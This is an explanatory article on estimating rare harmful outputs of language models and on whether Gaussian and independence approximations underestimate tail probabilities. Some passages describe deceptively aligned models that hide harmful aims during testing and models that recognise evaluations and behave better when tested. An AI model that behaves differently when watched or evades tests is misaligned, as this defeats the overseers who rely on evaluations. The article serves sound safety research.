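# Underestimated tail probabilities and the upper bounds a safety argument needs

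## Estimating the probability of a rare harmful output

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model shows a defined behaviour on a defined distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never reveal it. Developers train models to do well on average, but a model that does so can still produce something terrible on one input in a billion. The tail of a distribution is the range of extreme values that a quantity reaches only with small probability. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), alignment training tends to make undesirable responses atypical, pushing them toward the tails of the output distribution. Webb and colleagues studied the estimation problem for image classifiers in 2019, and later work on language models has adopted the formulation in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs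 in Language Models* (2024).

### The formal problem

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024), the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. Its owners want help with all sorts of projects, but they never want it to suggest, even once, an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must not occur even once in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not, although it is undesirable.

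Write $M$ for the assistant and $M(x)$ for the action it suggests in response to a description $x$. Write $D$ for the input distribution, a precise rule that fixes how likely each possible description is. Finally, $C$ is a detector: a program that returns 1 if an action would cause the harm in question and 0 if not. The wanted number is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

the probability that a random description from $D$ leads the assistant to an action that the detector flags.

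The probability $p$ depends on the distribution $D$ as well as the model. It counts whatever $C$ flags, which may differ from what people would call harm. The Alignment Research Center assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and is practical to run during training but not on every output afterwards (otherwise developers could simply filter the outputs). It concedes that nobody currently knows how to build one. By default, it imagines the detector as a weaker, trusted AI system with more time to examine each suggested action. If we grant the assumption, the remaining problem is purely mathematical but still hard.

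The definition treats only the inputs as random, but chatbots usually also choose their words at random, so the same question can get a safe answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, treats this as a detail because the random bits can be counted as part of the input, but it matters for testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B took the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of those hits may be mistakes by the automatic judge, which had 10,000 chances to err on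 each request, but one answer per request is still clearly a poor guide to what a model does over thousands.

### Why random sampling runs out

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ inputs, run the model on each, count the failures and divide by $n$. This works well if $p$ is comfortably larger than $1/n$. If $p$ is much smaller, the trouble is that the failures do not show up. The chance that all $n$ runs come back clean is

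$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

Suppose the true $p$ is one in a million. A tester with 10,000 samples then has a 99% chance of seeing nothing at all. Even a tester with a million samples has a 37% chance of seeing nothing. And if the first tester is (un)lucky enough to hit a failure, the smallest estimate above zero is one in 10,000, a hundred times the truth. So the tester reports either zero or a number that is far too large. As Wu and Hilton point out, an average that is almost always zero cannot separate a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. (A clean run does rule out large values of $p$, which is where confidence bounds start.)

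A usable estimate requires about ten observed failures, and even then the typical error is about a third of the true value. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about $10^6$ samples for an event with probability $10^{-5}$, which roughly matches this rule. At $10^{-12}$, the same rule requires ten trillion samples.

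Deliberately searching for failures helps, up to a point. Developers employ red teams, people or programs that try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and then train the model on whatever the team finds. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a distribution $D$ over inputs, each with some chance of eliciting misbehavior. A team that has failed a million times may have a success rate of zero or of one in a hundred million, and we cannot tell which from its record. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweights the results to the original distribution. But someone has to find the harmful inputs before they can be made common.

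Estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example, however. Wu and Hilton give the case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Cryptographers designed this function so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular 256-bit string. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate that a random input produces that string about one time in $2^{256}$. The hope behind the approximations below is that a neural network's inner workings can be used in a similar way, to estimate the probability of a harmful output without finding an input that causes one.

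### Why such small probabilities matter

Scale alone can produce failures that testing missed, even if users send exactly the kind of message that the testers tried. ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages per day according to OpenAI (2025), and the company had passed a billion active users by July 2026, according to CTV News. At 2.5 billion messages per day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), so they would probably miss it.

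The inputs a model receives in use usually differ from those testers assume. This difference, called distribution shift, can make a one-in-a-billion input common. For example, an attacker who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training, can send it all day. Hilton sees this as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities, and treats the probability on the test distribution more as a guide to worst-case behaviour than as a literal frequency.

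A harder case is a model that behaves well only while someone tests it. Hilton's example is a model that checks every input for signs of the current year, behaves as its developers want before 2032, and does something completely different from then on. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model may detect that the rest of each article doesn't match the new date. Alignment researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it has harmful aims and hides them during training and testing.

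The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate of $p$ could distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. Even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising tests will sometimes mistake a test for the real thing, so its $p$ on the test distribution is tiny but not negligible. A benign model's $p$ should be far smaller, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. But the argument depends heavily on the detector. If harmless actions trigger $C$ more often than the deceptive model mistakes a test for the real thing, false alarms will hide the difference between the models. The test distribution must also be broad enough to include, with some probability, an input that the deceptive model would take for a real opportunity.

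Milder forms of test-dependence are well documented. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model told its evaluators that it suspected a test, or refused to answer for that reason, about 13% of the time, and it generally behaved better after recognising a test. Anthropic, its developer, suspected an innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more salient. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) documents the phenomenon in experiments across 37 open models, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Whatever the motive, the samples used to estimate $p$ come from conditions that deployment does not reproduce.

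Perfect tests would not remove the problem either. A model typically spends more time in use than in training, so one that misbehaved at random with a constant, very low probability could finish training without misbehaving and still do so later in use.

### Two approximations

Both approximations use numbers from inside the network. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its final step converts the last activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 48,000 tokens in the small models that Wu and Hilton studied). In the simplest mode, the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

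Logits carry information that a count of failures discards. Suppose the harmful output is a single token. On any input, define the margin as that token's logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. The model outputs the harmful token when the margin is above zero. A thousand runs without a failure therefore give a thousand margins, which show how close the model came to producing the token.

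Gaussian extrapolation turns such values into a probability. Take any internal quantity that signals harm when it exceeds a threshold $t$, compute its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from ordinary samples, assume that it follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and read off the tail:

$$\hat p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The hat marks an estimate, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The formula gives about one in a million if the threshold lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and one in a billion if it lies 6 above. So if the true distance is 4.75, underestimating $\sigma$ by a fifth makes the estimated probability about a thousand times too low. The data come almost entirely from the middle of the distribution, and a thousand such values cannot test whether the normal curve still fits six standard deviations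 from the mean.

The Alignment Research Center describes a more ambitious version, which starts with a Gaussian over the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it finds the mean and covariance of the outputs and replaces their true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The estimate is the probability that the last layer's Gaussian assigns to the outcome "harm". In either version, the Gaussian is the fitted distribution, meaning the probability distribution that the estimate assumes for inputs or activations.

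The independence assumption treats events or components as unrelated, so that their joint probability is a product. If harm requires $k$ conditions to hold at once, and condition $i$ holds with probability $q_i$, then

$$\hat p = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_k.$$

In the center's example, the detector flags an action when its internal representation is too large in 20 specific directions simultaneously. Suppose a separate network feature makes each direction large, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. Multiplying these probabilities gives $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. This is too small to estimate by sampling, but ordinary samples are enough to measure each factor. Hilton imagines a similar approach for the 2032 model. An algorithm identifies three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check similar details, and determines that the bad behaviour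 follows if all three fire together. It can then assign that event a probability without anyone having written an article that activates all three. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the neurons fire independently.

### Which errors are dangerous

Suppose again that the true $p$ is one in a million, and that an analyst reports one in a billion. This error is anti-conservative because it understates the probability of harm. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the developer expects two or three harmful outputs daily and gets 2,500. An estimate of one in a thousand would also be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the error would be conservative because it overstates the probability. Conservative errors can still cause false alarms and misdirected auditing effort, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) mention in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and a developer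 might shelve a useful model unnecessarily. But underestimates, in the words of Jones and colleagues, give developers a false sense of security.

"One in a billion" is also a point estimate, a single best guess with no statement of how far off it may be. A point estimate may come from an unbiased procedure, one whose average over many repetitions equals the true value, but any single estimate can still be far off. For example, the fraction of failures in 1,000 random samples is an unbiased estimate of $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, the estimate is zero in about 999 repetitions out of 1,000, and in the remaining repetition it is one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times too high.

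An upper bound is a number that the true probability does not exceed if stated assumptions hold. One in a thousand and one in 100,000 would both be correct upper bounds here, though the second is more useful. One in a billion would be too low, however sophisticated the method behind it. A conservative estimate is easy to confuse with an upper bound because both are on the high side, but a bound comes with a reason why $p$ cannot be higher. The analyst who reported one in a thousand as a best guess may have overestimated only by luck, and may underestimate on the next model.

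Two questions remain. The first is which way the approximations err. If Gaussian fits and products of probabilities were always too low, or always too high, developers could allow for the error. The early evidence is mixed. Hilton recalls that a Gaussian failed to capture the tails of a language model's logits, while Parulekar and Liu report mainly overestimates from a method that assumes independence. The second question is what a safety argument may rest on. Anyone who wants to release the engineering assistant has to argue that $p$ is below some acceptable limit, and it is far from obvious that a best guess below that limit is enough.

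## Which way a Gaussian approximation errs in the tail

There is a good reason to expect bell curves inside a network. A typical internal quantity is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of activations from the layer before, and the central limit theorem describes such sums when their terms are independent. Take independent random variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with the same distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. Their standardised sum is $W_n = (X_1 + \dots + X_n)/\sqrt{n}$. For every fixed threshold $t$,

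$$\Pr(W_n > t) \to 1 - \Phi(t) \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The theorem makes the difference between the two probabilities small. This is enough near the centre, where the probabilities themselves are large. Far into the tail, both are close to zero, so their difference is small even when one is many times the other. If the true probability is one in a million and the approximation gives one in a billion, the error is less than one in a million, but the estimate is a thousand times too small.

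The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér met this problem in insurance, where the sum is a company's total claims. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938), he let the threshold grow with $n$ and pointed out that the central limit theorem then shows only that the true tail probability and its Gaussian approximation both go to zero. That result is obvious, and an insurer needs the ratio of the two probabilities.

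### Why the standard error bound does not help

The Berry–Esseen inequality puts a number on the theorem's accuracy:

$$\sup_t \left| \Pr(W_n \le t) - \Phi(t) \right| \le \frac{C\beta}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \beta = \mathbb{E}|X_1|^3.$$

The left side is the largest gap between the two distribution functions across all thresholds. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, lowered the constant $C$ to 0.4748 and noted that $\beta$ is always at least 1. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) uses 0.4690.

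To certify a tail probability of one in a billion with this inequality, an analyst would need an error term below $10^{-9}$, even if the Gaussian tail were zero. That requires $\sqrt{n}$ of at least $0.469 \times 10^9$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$ summands. With 10,000 summands, the error term is 0.0047, so the inequality cannot certify a probability below about half a percent.

A better constant would hardly change this. Esseen showed in 1956 that $C$ cannot be smaller than 0.4097, which would still leave $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ summands. (A proof by He and Cheng shows that the inequality does hold with this smallest constant once $n$ is large enough, but their explicit threshold is about $2e^{10^{17}}$.) Coin tosses show why the error shrinks so slowly. In 100 fair tosses, the probability of exactly 50 heads is 8%, so the true distribution function jumps by 0.08 at that point, and any continuous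 curve must miss it by at least 0.04 on one side of the jump. Another version of the inequality has an error term that falls as the threshold moves out, but its constant is about 30, and at six standard deviations it still requires about $2 \times 10^{16}$ summands.

This guarantee covers every distribution with a finite $\beta$, so a particular Gaussian estimate may be far more accurate than the guarantee implies. We can tell only if we know something about the shape of the distribution.

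### Reading the sign from the third and fourth cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first is the mean and the second the variance. For a quantity with variance 1, the third cumulant $\kappa_3$ is the skewness, which is positive if the long tail is on the right. The fourth, $\kappa_4$, is the excess kurtosis, which is positive if the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero. Cumulants of independent variables add, so if $n$ independent, identically distributed variables each have skewness $\gamma_3$ and excess kurtosis $\gamma_4$, their standardised sum has $\kappa_3 = \gamma_3/\sqrt{n}$ and $\kappa_4 = \gamma_4/n$.

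The Edgeworth expansion uses these numbers to correct the Gaussian tail. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, its first terms are

$$\Pr(W_n > t) \approx 1 - \Phi(t) + \varphi(t)\left[\frac{\kappa_3}{6}(t^2 - 1) + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}(t^3 - 3t) + \frac{\kappa_3^2}{72}(t^5 - 10t^3 + 15t)\right].$$

The first two corrections give the sign of the error. When $t$ exceeds 1, the factor $t^2 - 1$ is positive, so right skew puts more probability in the upper tail than the Gaussian does. A Gaussian estimate of harm is then too low, which is anti-conservative. Left skew makes the estimate too high. When $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, the fourth cumulant has a similar effect, with heavy tails making the Gaussian estimate too low and light tails making it too high.

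For the size of the error, this additive form is treacherous. At six standard deviations, a skewness of $-0.3$ makes the first correction about $-11$ times the Gaussian tail itself, so stopping there gives a negative probability. It is better to put the corrections in an exponent. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence*, give the form

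$$\frac{\Pr(W > t)}{1 - \Phi(t)} \approx \exp\left\{\frac{\kappa_3 t^3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4 - 3\kappa_3^2}{24}\,t^4\right\}.$$

Because of the powers of $t$, very slight departures from a Gaussian matter far into the tail. A skewness of 0.05 would be invisible in a histogram, but at six standard deviations, where the Gaussian gives a probability of one in a billion, it makes the true probability about four times larger. Skewness this small is also hard to measure, because an estimate from a thousand samples of a roughly normal quantity is typically off by about 0.08. An analyst with that many samples may not know whether the correction raises or lowers the tail probability.

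The Gaussian approximation can be quite good if a quantity is a sum of many comparable, independent terms. For example, with 10,000 summands that each have a skewness of 1, the true tail at six standard deviations is only about 40% above the Gaussian one, although the Berry–Esseen bound does not guarantee this accuracy. *Martingale central limit theorems in p-Wasserstein distance* (2026) gives the general rule that, for $n$ summands, the Gaussian's relative error at threshold $t$ is of order $(1+t^3)/\sqrt{n}$ for thresholds up to order $n^{1/6}$, and that this range cannot be improved in general. Moving the threshold ten times further out with the same relative accuracy therefore requires a million times as many summands.

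Liu and colleagues prove that the same correction factor holds without exact independence when the summands are bounded and each depends on only a few others. The formula then uses the cumulants of the sum itself. Activations in a network may share much wider influences, such as the topic of the input, and then no such result applies automatically.

### The exact exponent for sums

When the threshold grows in proportion to $n$, a handful of corrections is no longer enough. Cramér's large-deviation theorem covers this case. Define

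$$K(h) = \log \mathbb{E}\,e^{hX_1}, \qquad I(a) = \sup_h\,[\,ha - K(h)\,].$$

The function $I$ is called the rate function. For any $a$ above the mean that the summands can exceed,

$$\Pr(X_1 + \dots + X_n \ge na) = e^{-nI(a) + o(n)},$$

where $o(n)$ stands for a term that grows more slowly than $n$. So the theorem is exact about the exponential rate, though it leaves a slower-varying factor open.

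The proof uses a trick that Cramér credits to the actuary Fredrik Esscher. Multiply the probability of each value $y$ by a factor proportional to $e^{hy}$, and choose $h$ so that the distant threshold becomes the new mean. The central limit theorem is accurate there. Undoing the reweighting then gives the original tail. (Importance sampling rests on the same idea.)

Expanding the rate function around the mean shows what a Gaussian fit leaves out. For summands with mean 0 and variance 1,

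$$I(a) = \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{\gamma_3}{6}a^3 - \frac{\gamma_4 - 3\gamma_3^2}{24}a^4 - \cdots$$

For a Gaussian, $I(a)$ is exactly $a^2/2$, so a Gaussian approximation replaces the true rate function with a parabola that matches it at the mean. The Gaussian estimate is too low if the true curve lies below the parabola at the threshold, and too high if it lies above. The gap is multiplied by $n$ in the exponent, so doubling the number of summands at a fixed $a$ roughly squares the factor by which the Gaussian estimate is wrong.

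At one extreme, the summands are bounded. The sum then has a largest possible value, as Cramér observed, and the true probability of exceeding it is zero, but the Gaussian approximation still gives about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ for 101 heads in 100 tosses. At the other extreme, the summands have such heavy tails that $\mathbb{E}\,e^{hX_1}$ is infinite for every positive $h$. Then $I(a)$ is zero above the mean, the tail of the sum falls more slowly than any exponential in $n$, and the Gaussian estimate becomes far too low.

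### A count of rare features and a hundred coin tosses

Suppose a network has a thousand features that fire independently, each on one input in a hundred. The number active on a random input is then close to a Poisson variable with mean 10, the standard model for counts of rare events:

$$\Pr(N = k) = e^{-10}\,\frac{10^k}{k!}.$$

Adding these terms from $k = 30$ upwards gives a probability of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ that 30 or more features are active. The fitted Gaussian has mean 10 and standard deviation $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Since counts are whole numbers, the usual continuity correction starts the tail at 29.5, which is 6.17 standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian probability is $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$, some 700 times too low. (Without the continuity correction, it is about 2,000 times too low.)

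For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the Gaussian approximation overestimates the probability of at least 90 heads by a factor of about 90. About $1.94 \times 10^{13}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible sequences have 90 or more heads, so the probability is $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Gaussian has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, so the continuity-corrected threshold of 89.5 is 7.9 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$.

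| | Poisson count of 30 or more | 90 or more heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Gaussian | $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Gaussian with the skewness term | $8.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Gaussian with both terms in the exponent | $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Gaussian with the full rate function | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$ |

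The Poisson count has a skewness of 0.32 and an excess kurtosis of 0.1, so the first correction has the right sign. But it overshoots by a factor of more than 300, and the next term cancels nearly all of the first correction. This far into the tail, a few cumulants can give the direction of the error but not a usable estimate. The correction works better for the coin tosses, whose skewness is zero by symmetry and whose excess kurtosis is $-2/n$. Their correction factor is $\exp\{-t^4/(12n)\}$, which removes most of the error.

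The full rate function comes within a few percent in both cases. This last row multiplies $e^{-nI(a)}$ by the factor $(1-\Phi(t))\,e^{t^2/2}$, in the manner of *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* (2012), which tests its formula on fair random signs and finds that the error shrinks as $n$ grows. The catch is that the calculation requires the average of an exponential of the quantity. For coins and Poisson counts this has a simple formula, but for a network's logits nobody has one. (Where it is available, the same average also yields a guaranteed upper bound.)

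The Gaussian overestimates the lower tail of the Poisson count. The probability that no feature is active is $e^{-10}$, or $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, while the Gaussian gives $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$, about 29 times too high. If the network subtracts the count from a harm score, the lower tail of the count becomes the upper tail of the score, so the Gaussian estimate is conservative for the same thousand features.

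### Heavy and light tails inside networks

The cleanest case for a Gaussian approximation is a wide network with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with Gaussian inputs. These networks alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed function to each number. The weighted sums at each layer are close to Gaussian, and the fourth cumulant of a single sum shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the width. Even so, when Wu and colleagues tried Gaussian extrapolation on rare outputs of such networks, most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants.

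Random weights also show that the skewness of the activations does not determine which way a Gaussian approximation errs in the upper tail. A common choice for the fixed function is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to a standard normal variable, it produces a right skew of about 1.6. But the next layer multiplies these activations by weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, and flipping the sign of every weight into a neuron turns right skew into left skew. So skewness raises the upper tail for about half of such neurons and lowers it for the others.

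Training can change this pattern, since a trained network's weights are not random. No general theorem describes the resulting tails, but simple models of common components indicate whether each one makes the tails heavier or lighter.

Rarely firing features are the most obvious source of heavy tails. A feature that is active with probability $q$ has skewness $(1-2q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is about 10 when $q$ is one in a hundred and about 32 when it is one in a thousand. It takes ten thousand independent, equally weighted features with $q = 0.01$ to bring the skewness of their sum down to 0.1. A rare event affects the upper tail this way if it raises the score. A feature that suppresses harm and is active on 99% of inputs has the same effect, because the score jumps when the feature is inactive.

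Products of activations also fatten tails. Many networks contain gates, which multiply one computed number by another. As a simple model, take the product of two independent standard normal variables. It has mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, but its excess kurtosis is 6. The probability that the product exceeds 6 is $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts this probability at about one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of roughly 370,000. Widening the earlier layers doesn't reduce this error, because the two factors are already exactly Gaussian.

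The product behaves this way because, once one factor is fixed, the other is a Gaussian whose spread depends on it. Something similar can happen in attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. When attention averages over a hundred tokens, their independent variations largely cancel, so the result has a smaller spread than when attention concentrates on one token. If the distribution for each input is Gaussian with the same centre but a spread that varies by input, the fourth cumulant of the overall distribution is three times the variance of the conditional variance. This is never negative, so variation in the spread can only make the tails heavier.

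Mixtures of input types can have the same effect. Suppose 99% of inputs are prose and 1% are computer code, and a quantity has mean 0 on both, with standard deviation 1 on prose and 3 on code. It exceeds 6 with probability $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, almost entirely because of the code. A Gaussian fitted to the mixture gives $3.9 \times 10^{-9}$, which is nearly 60,000 times too low.

A mixture can also have thinner tails than the Gaussian fitted to it. If two equally common input types have the same spread but different centres, the gap between the centres inflates the fitted standard deviation, and the Gaussian overestimates the tail probability. With centres at $-2$ and 2 and a spread of 1 around each, the probability of a value six overall standard deviations above the mean is below $10^{-30}$, while the Gaussian gives one in a billion.

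Several other features of networks thin the tails. Some units saturate: their output levels off at a maximum however strong the input is. A hundred independent units, each stuck at $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, are equivalent to the earlier coin tosses. Bounded inputs also thin the tails. A pixel has a maximum brightness, and a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs. Every logit therefore has a largest attainable value, and the Gaussian is too high for any threshold beyond it. In the same tail, the Gaussian can be too low at moderate thresholds and too high near the maximum.

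Normalisation is probably more important in practice. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the logits. This caps the logits and removes differences in magnitude between inputs, which were one of the sources of heavy tails described above. The cap may be too high to affect the tail much. If a vector of fixed length points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the probability that a given component exceeds six standard deviations is only about a third lower than the Gaussian figure.

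Parulekar and Liu, drawing on earlier studies, describe the activations of trained language models as heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers, and add that this structure can survive whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations and equalises variances. This is some evidence that a Gaussian approximation would underestimate tail probabilities. However, they work with activations from before the final normalisation, whereas Gaussian extrapolation is usually applied to logits, which come after it. Heavy tails in the activations need not carry over to the logits.

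A Gaussian approximation is likely to underestimate the tail where rare features, gates or uneven spreads push a harm score upwards. No theorem can show that it always does, because a hundred saturated units are a counterexample. But an analyst cannot safely assume that the Gaussian does not underestimate the tail, because the ordinary samples used to fit it may be too few to determine even the sign of the skewness.

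## Which way an independence assumption errs

When an estimate multiplies probabilities together, the direction of its error depends on whether the events tend to happen together, and on whether harm requires all of them or only one. Take two events $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let $c$ be the amount by which the probability of both exceeds the product $q_1q_2$. Then

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) = q_1q_2 + c, \qquad \Pr(A \text{ or } B) = 1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2) - c.$$

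If the events tend to occur together, $c$ is positive. The independence assumption then understates the probability that both happen and overstates the probability that at least one does. If the events tend to exclude each other, both errors change sign.

The two errors are equal in absolute size but very different relative to the true probabilities. Suppose each event has a probability of 1%, and half of the inputs that trigger $A$ also trigger $B$. Both happen on 0.5% of inputs, but the product is 0.01%, which is 50 times too low. At least one happens on 1.5% of inputs, and the independence formula gives 1.99%, which is only a third too high. For $k$ events, the formula for "at least one" overestimates by at most a factor of $k$ and underestimates by at most a factor of about 1.6. A product can be wrong by any factor, so the serious errors arise when harm requires several conditions at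 once.

### Inputs of different types

Positive dependence is common because inputs differ. A question about chemistry makes many chemistry-related features more likely at the same time. Suppose that every input has a type and that, among inputs of one type, $k$ conditions hold independently, each with probability $\theta$. The value of $\theta$ varies from type to type. Each condition then has an overall probability of $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, so the independence assumption gives $(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^k$. The true probability that all $k$ hold is the average of $\theta^k$ over types. Since $\theta^k$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

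$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^k.$$

For two or more conditions, the two sides are equal only if $\theta$ is the same for every type. For exactly two, they differ by the variance of $\theta$. The same argument applied to $1-\theta$ shows that all the conditions also fail together more often than independence predicts, so the independence formula overestimates the probability that at least one holds.

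The gap grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose three conditions each hold on one input in a thousand, but only on chemistry questions, which make up 1% of inputs. Among those questions, each condition holds 10% of the time, independently of the others. Multiplying the three overall probabilities gives $10^{-9}$, but the true probability is $0.01 \times 0.1^3 = 10^{-5}$, so the estimate is 10,000 times too low. Each further condition of this kind would multiply the error by 100.

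The proof relies on all the conditions becoming more likely on the same types of input. If two conditions have different probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the gap is the covariance of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which can be negative. For example, a feature that fires only on computer code and one that fires only on poetry may never fire together, and then the product of their probabilities overestimates the chance that both fire.

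### Association and its opposite

A more general result does not require anyone to identify the types. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1967), in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, call random variables $T_1, \dots, T_n$ associated if

$$\operatorname{Cov}[f(T_1,\dots,T_n),\, g(T_1,\dots,T_n)] \ge 0$$

for all functions $f$ and $g$ that never decrease when one of their arguments increases (and for which the covariance exists). To get the product inequality, let $f$ equal 1 when the first $k-1$ variables all exceed their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ do the same for variable $k$ alone. Neither function ever decreases, so the probability that all $k$ variables exceed their thresholds is at least the probability for the first $k-1$ times the probability for the last. Repeating the step gives

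$$\Pr(T_1 > t_1, \dots, T_k > t_k) \ge \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(T_i > t_i).$$

Random variables are associated if any two nondecreasing functions of them have nonnegative covariance. Independent variables are associated, and so are nondecreasing functions of associated variables. In a network with independent inputs, no negative weights, and rectifiers between its layers, every activation is a nondecreasing function of the inputs. Multiplying the activations' individual probabilities of being large therefore cannot overestimate the probability that they are all large together. Real networks have many negative weights and their inputs are not independent, so we can't use this result to tell whether the product is too high or too low for them.

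*Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983) defines the opposite property, negative association, and shows that it reverses the product inequality. Sampling without replacement has this property, because every item drawn leaves fewer for the other draws. Something similar happens when parts of a network share a fixed total. In attention, the weights that one token gives to the others add up to 1, so no two tokens can each receive more than half. Multiplying their separate probabilities of receiving more than half would give this impossible event a positive probability.

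### Twenty features at one percent

In the Alignment Research Center's example of 20 features, each active on one input in a hundred, an independence assumption puts the probability that all 20 are active together at $10^{-40}$. If one rare kind of request, with a probability of $10^{-9}$, activates all 20, the true probability is at least $10^{-9}$, which is $10^{31}$ times the estimate.

Ordinary measurements would not reveal the dependence between features. The rare request accounts for only one in ten million of each feature's activations, so it produces a correlation of about $10^{-7}$ between any two features. Detecting a correlation that small takes on the order of $10^{14}$ samples, whereas the request itself would turn up in about a billion.

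Without any assumption about dependence, the individual probabilities determine only a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i - (k-1)\Big) \le \Pr(\text{all } k) \le \min_i q_i.$$

The upper limit holds because the events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest one happens. For the 20 features, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and it is 1% if the features are active on exactly the same inputs. So the independence assumption alone accounts for the 38 orders of magnitude between 1% and $10^{-40}$. An analyst could lower the upper limit by measuring how often a group of three features is active at once, since all 20 cannot be active more often than that. But this measurement relies on sampling, so it can't certify a smaller probability than direct sampling of the full event would.

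For "at least one", there is a safe rule that costs very little. The union bound is the sum of the probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i.$$

The union bound, which is the sum of the events' probabilities, holds under every form of dependence because an input that triggers several events is counted once for each. If there are 20 routes to harm with a probability of one in a million each, the union bound is 20 in a million. The independence formula gives almost exactly the same number (lower by about one part in 100,000), so there is little reason to use it instead. If the same inputs trigger all 20 routes, the union bound is 20 times too high, which is a conservative error. The bound also applies to repeated uses of a model over a deployment.

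### Why removing correlations is not enough

Two quantities can have zero correlation and still be extreme together. In the earlier mixture of prose and computer code, a quantity had standard deviation 1 on prose and 3 on the 1% of inputs that are code. Two such quantities that are independent within each type of input have exactly zero correlation. Each exceeds 6 with probability $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, so assuming independence gives a probability of $5.2 \times 10^{-8}$ that both do. The true probability is $5.2 \times 10^{-6}$, a hundred times higher, because when one quantity is large, the input is nearly always code. A joint Gaussian with the right variances gives $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, which is far too low because it also underestimates each quantity's tail.

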